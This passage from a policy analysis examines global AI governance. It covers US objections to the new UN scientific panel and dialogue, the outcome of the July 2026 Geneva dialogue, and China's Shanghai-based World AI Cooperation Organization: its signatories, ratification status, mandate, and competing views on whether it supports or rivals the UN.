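The United States let the General Assembly create the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025, but forced a vote on the panel's members the following February. Its delegate appealed to sovereignty, then called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

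The United States opposes global AI standards but has not ruled out all international coordination. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). He added that the administration had not decided how to proceed.

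The European Union supports the new UN bodies but wants something different from them than China does. In its 2026 Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it asked for AI grounded in international human rights law, a panel free of outside pressure, and a real role for companies and civil society. The EU did not call the UN the main channel there, and it already has binding rules to offer as a model.

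Developing countries come closest to China's view, but for their own reasons. The Group of 77, which speaks jointly with China at the UN, called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI and wanted member states at its centre. But most of its statement was about money, computing power, data and training. Moses Jeres, a Zambian diplomat, said at China's July briefing that computing power was the limiting factor for most African countries. These governments don't necessarily want to swap American suppliers for Chinese ones. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, which users can download and run themselves. Jia's definition of sovereignty as free choice of products appeals to countries facing that choice. It also suits China, as a seller that Washington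 is trying to keep out.

Human rights groups mostly want the UN involved, but on terms that China's texts do not offer. After the Geneva meeting, a group of civil society organisations called for national AI rules based on human rights law and for bans, including one on biometric mass surveillance, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, points out that the joint statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Japan's statement did not mention them either, so the omission is weak evidence of hostility to rights.

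### What the first Global Dialogue produced

The dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. China's emphasis on development is therefore closer to what governments as a group asked for than to what the other groups did.

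The meeting produced no treaty or rules. Its main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they saw: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The co-chairs called the UN a "distinctive convening platform", which is much weaker than "main channel". Their four areas include no ban on biometric surveillance.

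The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! thought universal access to AI was the only recurring theme on which the dialogue could deliver commitments. At the Brookings meeting, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without writing new frameworks. The dialogue may not last long enough to do even that. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, while the panel's members serve until February 2029.

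On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres urged the Security Council to work towards common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His proposals are closer to governing AI than anything China has spelled out since 2023.

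Around the same time, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. The draft states that AI should not be the privilege of a few countries or companies, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). The committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia's authorship probably reduced support for the text, so the count is an imperfect measure of enthusiasm for the UN. Still, the 79 votes in favor were well short of the 117 for the scientific panel in February. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

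## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its relation to the UN

While diplomats in New York set up the scientific panel and the annual dialogue, China was recruiting members for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a legally independent body outside the UN, based in Shanghai. China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. That position is easy to reconcile with WAICO if the organisation mostly provides training and equipment, but hard to reconcile if it ends up making rules for AI.

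### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China released its 2025 Action Plan the same day. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and in June 2026 the government said it was speeding up preparations. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the proposal as an answer to developing countries' calls to narrow the gap in digital technology and AI.

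Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers. Many other governments sent representatives to Shanghai that week but did not sign. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference.

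China thus took WAICO from proposal to signature in just under a year. That seems quick compared with the UN dialogue, but the dialogue has now met, while in November China was still trying to get WAICO running.

### Who has joined, and whether the treaty is in force

The Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) reported that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. That brought the total to 37, all listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies.

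| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
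| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organization had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Guo did not name the newest member.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. The population figure is generous, since the usual data give a share of about 40 per cent, and China alone makes up more than two-fifths of that.

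The United States, Japan and every member of the European Union are missing from the list. So is India, which sent a mid-level delegation to the conference but did not sign. According to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in India's World, India is the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to stay out. The explainer attributes this to worries about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of India's relations with China. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are spending heavily on AI, are not among the 37 either, nor are Egypt and Nigeria. WAICO's membership is therefore broad but much narrower than "the Global South".

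Signing a treaty of this kind does not normally bind a state. The state must also ratify or accept it, and enough others must do the same before it enters into force. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, and Guo said that China was the first to do so. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news outlet, reported on 18 November that Russia's government had also accepted it. The announcements do not give a date for entry into force or the number of ratifications required. So WAICO is a political commitment by 38 governments, two of which have reported completing their own procedures.

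### What the agreement sets up

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Following the Charter's purposes does not make a body part of the UN. The ITU is a UN agency because it has an agreement with the UN giving it that status, which most intergovernmental organisations do not have.

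According to SESEC, a Council takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state may join. SESEC mentions no seat for companies or civil society, so on this description WAICO is more strictly multilateral than the ITU.

SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation's work:

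- helping members build AI skills, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- matching countries that want AI with those that supply it, and encouraging shared open-source software;
- supporting the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

Technical standards are not on that list, but they appear in other summaries. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a telecoms body of former Soviet states, put "harmonizing technical standards" and "ensuring interoperability of solutions" among WAICO's main functions in its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). India's World also includes standards and interoperability in the mandate. These are paraphrases, and "harmonizing" could mean comparing members' existing standards, encouraging them all to adopt ISO's, or writing new ones in Shanghai.

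Neither SESEC nor the foreign ministry describes WAICO's voting rule, its budget, its members' obligations or how members can leave. The voting rule and the budget will do much to determine what kind of organization WAICO becomes. If each state has one vote and the members share the costs, the others could outvote China. If China pays for nearly everything, the others may hesitate to outvote it, whatever the formal rule. SESEC added that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

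In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, outlined a much stronger WAICO, with binding safety standards, compliance checks, a technology transfer fund and a shared pool of computing power. Huang modelled the checks on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Affected communities and developers would sit on an advisory council with a voice equal to that of governments. The summaries of the signed agreement do not mention inspections, binding standards or such a council.

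### Does WAICO supplement the UN or compete with it?

China says that WAICO helps the UN. SESEC's third priority reflects this, and Guo said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. On this view there is no contradiction, because governments would discuss rules at the UN while WAICO trained engineers. Regional development banks already do comparable work outside the UN, and few people think they threaten it.

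China's officials also point to UN Secretary-General Guterres, who attended the signing. The next day Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The remark shows goodwill, but it is weak evidence of how WAICO will relate to the UN, because it describes only where WAICO came from. Guterres also told the conference that a "handful of countries" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a say, which is an argument for a universal body.

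The comparison with the 2023 Initiative actually cuts the other way. China then wanted states to discuss a new institution within the UN framework. It ended up creating one through a treaty that its foreign minister signed in Shanghai, with no General Assembly resolution behind it. Russia's decree tells its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, so China seems to keep the treaty's records, a job the UN secretary-general does for hundreds of multilateral treaties. (Host governments often do it as well, so not much hangs on this.)

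WAICO also conflicts with one of Beijing's own premises, that a body governing AI should be universal. It has 38 members, the same number as the OECD, and leaves out 155 of the UN's 193. China can reply that any state may join WAICO, whereas the OECD chooses its members. That difference is real, but WAICO is not universal while most governments remain outside it.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 regards WAICO as a parallel institution led by Beijing. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, Caster argued that WAICO can serve China's purposes without replacing existing forums, as long as it makes China's approach to AI, with strong state control and little regard for human rights law, seem normal. Officials would train and governments would coordinate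 at WAICO, and members would then promote the same approach in more influential forums, including the UN.

This claim is more careful than "China is building a rival UN", and it explains how China could sincerely back both bodies. It is also mostly a forecast. Caster conceded that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful", and the Council has yet to start work, so it cannot have normalised anything. The best hint in Caster's favour comes from a supporter of the project, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. Xinhua reported that he told the Shanghai conference WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI, which is a bigger role than supplementing the UN.

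Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, explains the timing by arguing that Washington is retreating from international talks on cyber and AI norms, that Beijing wants to show leadership in its place, and that it hopes to win developing countries over to a "state-centric governance vision". The American votes and speeches at the UN described above support his claim about Washington. But Beijing could pursue the aims he describes by making WAICO either support the UN or compete with it. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, adds in the same article that China is concentrating on areas where it has an advantage, such as technical standards, training and coalitions of developing countries, rather than trying to redesign AI governance as a whole.

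Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO looks mostly like "an institutionalized container" for things China already does with individual countries, and that it may be a mistake to start by treating it as a maker of norms. The pledges Xi made at the conference fit this description: AI training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings. India's World gives the number of training places as 5,000 over five years. Even if all of them went to the 37 members other than China, each country would get about 27 a year, which would help a small country like Lesotho but make little difference in one as large as Indonesia.

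Chinese AI spreads without WAICO, so the idea that the organization serves Chinese exports needs some care. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models. In the last week of June 2026, before anyone had signed the agreement, developers there used Chinese models 78 per cent more than American ones. These developers are probably more sensitive to price than most buyers, so the figure overstates China's share of the whole market. Indian companies also use Chinese models to save money, although India stayed out of WAICO. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, pointed out in the CEIAS collection that models anyone can download earn their makers little. If WAICO does help Chinese exporters, the revenue is more likely to come from data centres, cloud services and cameras than from the models themselves.

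Blablová's account fits what China has announced so far better than Caster's does, but the two overlap. Blablová also expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and thinks norms may spread with Chinese infrastructure and models. A country that builds its public services on Chinese systems might adopt Chinese practices on safety or data without voting for them. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier than Western ones to talk into breaking their safety rules, but thinks WAICO might help by encouraging better testing.

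China's account of WAICO's relation to the UN will look right if WAICO brings its work to the UN dialogue's next session in May 2027, runs projects jointly with UN agencies, and leaves principles and rules to the UN. Observer status at the General Assembly would be weaker evidence, because many bodies that do little with the UN have it. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2015, obtained it within three years.

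Caster's reading would be stronger if the WAICO Council adopted its own AI principles and members then jointly proposed them in other forums. Voting records would also help test it if researchers compared them with how the same states voted before July 2026. Many members already sided with China on sovereignty and human rights, so later agreement alone would not show that WAICO had changed any member's position.

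WAICO's budgets and contracts would provide evidence for or against Blablová's reading. They would support it if most of the money went on training and equipment, the suppliers were mainly Chinese, and the projects resembled those China was already running. If WAICO regularly matched members with Brazilian, Indian or European suppliers, the reading would fit less well, and the organization would be more useful to its members.

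### If WAICO endorsed a standard for facial recognition

Suppose that in 2028 the WAICO Council endorses a standard for police cameras that match faces against a watch list. WAICO has not endorsed any standard, and its first seems more likely to cover AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), since China launched an initiative on trust and interoperability between agents at the July conference. This example uses facial recognition because it is the case WAICO's critics fear and the steps are easy to follow.

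The Council could probably endorse such a standard under the agreement as the summaries describe it. It can create a working group, and harmonising standards is among the functions that RCC lists. Chinese camera makers could supply the draft through their government or as invited experts, if the working group's rules allow it. None of the summaries mentions requiring members to apply the result, so the endorsement would be advisory.

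A member state or a Chinese company would submit the text to the ITU as a contribution, so WAICO would not need a seat of its own. Finding two members to support the new work item would be easy, but approval would be harder. If states moved the text to the traditional approval route, as they did with the earlier face-recognition draft, a single European objection would block it even with 38 governments in favour.

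The size of WAICO's membership would matter more in a vote on which route to use, or at the assembly that meets every four years, but its members make up only a fifth of the ITU's. Its political effect might be larger than its effect on votes. European diplomats opposed a draft from China Telecom in 2021, but some might prefer to negotiate over one that Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia had endorsed.

Getting the text adopted by ISO and IEC would be harder still. China's national standards body could propose it to their joint committee on biometrics, but it would need a two-thirds majority, and WAICO members would count towards that only if their national bodies take part in the committee. The committee would also want to know what the text added to the existing ISO/IEC standard on biometrics in video surveillance.

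Procurement is the easy route, because a government needs nobody else's consent. An interior ministry could copy the WAICO standard into its next tender, and suppliers would have to meet it. China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia are all outside the WTO's procurement agreement, so they would not be bound by its preference for international standards. If the WAICO standard closely followed one vendor's product, as the ITU's street-light standard reportedly followed ZTE's, that vendor would start with an advantage.

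Serbia would be a good test of the standard's influence. Its police worked with Huawei on cameras for Belgrade years before WAICO existed, so it does not need the standard to buy them. A text endorsed by 38 governments might still help a minister defend the purchase. But Serbia is a candidate for EU membership, and the EU's AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except in narrowly defined cases. To join, Serbia would have to follow that law whatever WAICO recommended.

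Trade law could make the standard harder to ignore, but only if WAICO counts as an international body. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, such a body must be open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. In 2012 WTO judges ruled that an agreement on tuna fishing did not qualify because countries could join it only by invitation. WAICO is open to "any state", according to SESEC, but the WTO's members include the European Union, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Unless WAICO is open to all three, an exporter whose cameras failed a WAICO-based regulation would have a good argument that the regulation did not rest on an international standard. Beijing seems very unlikely to admit Taiwan to meet this requirement.
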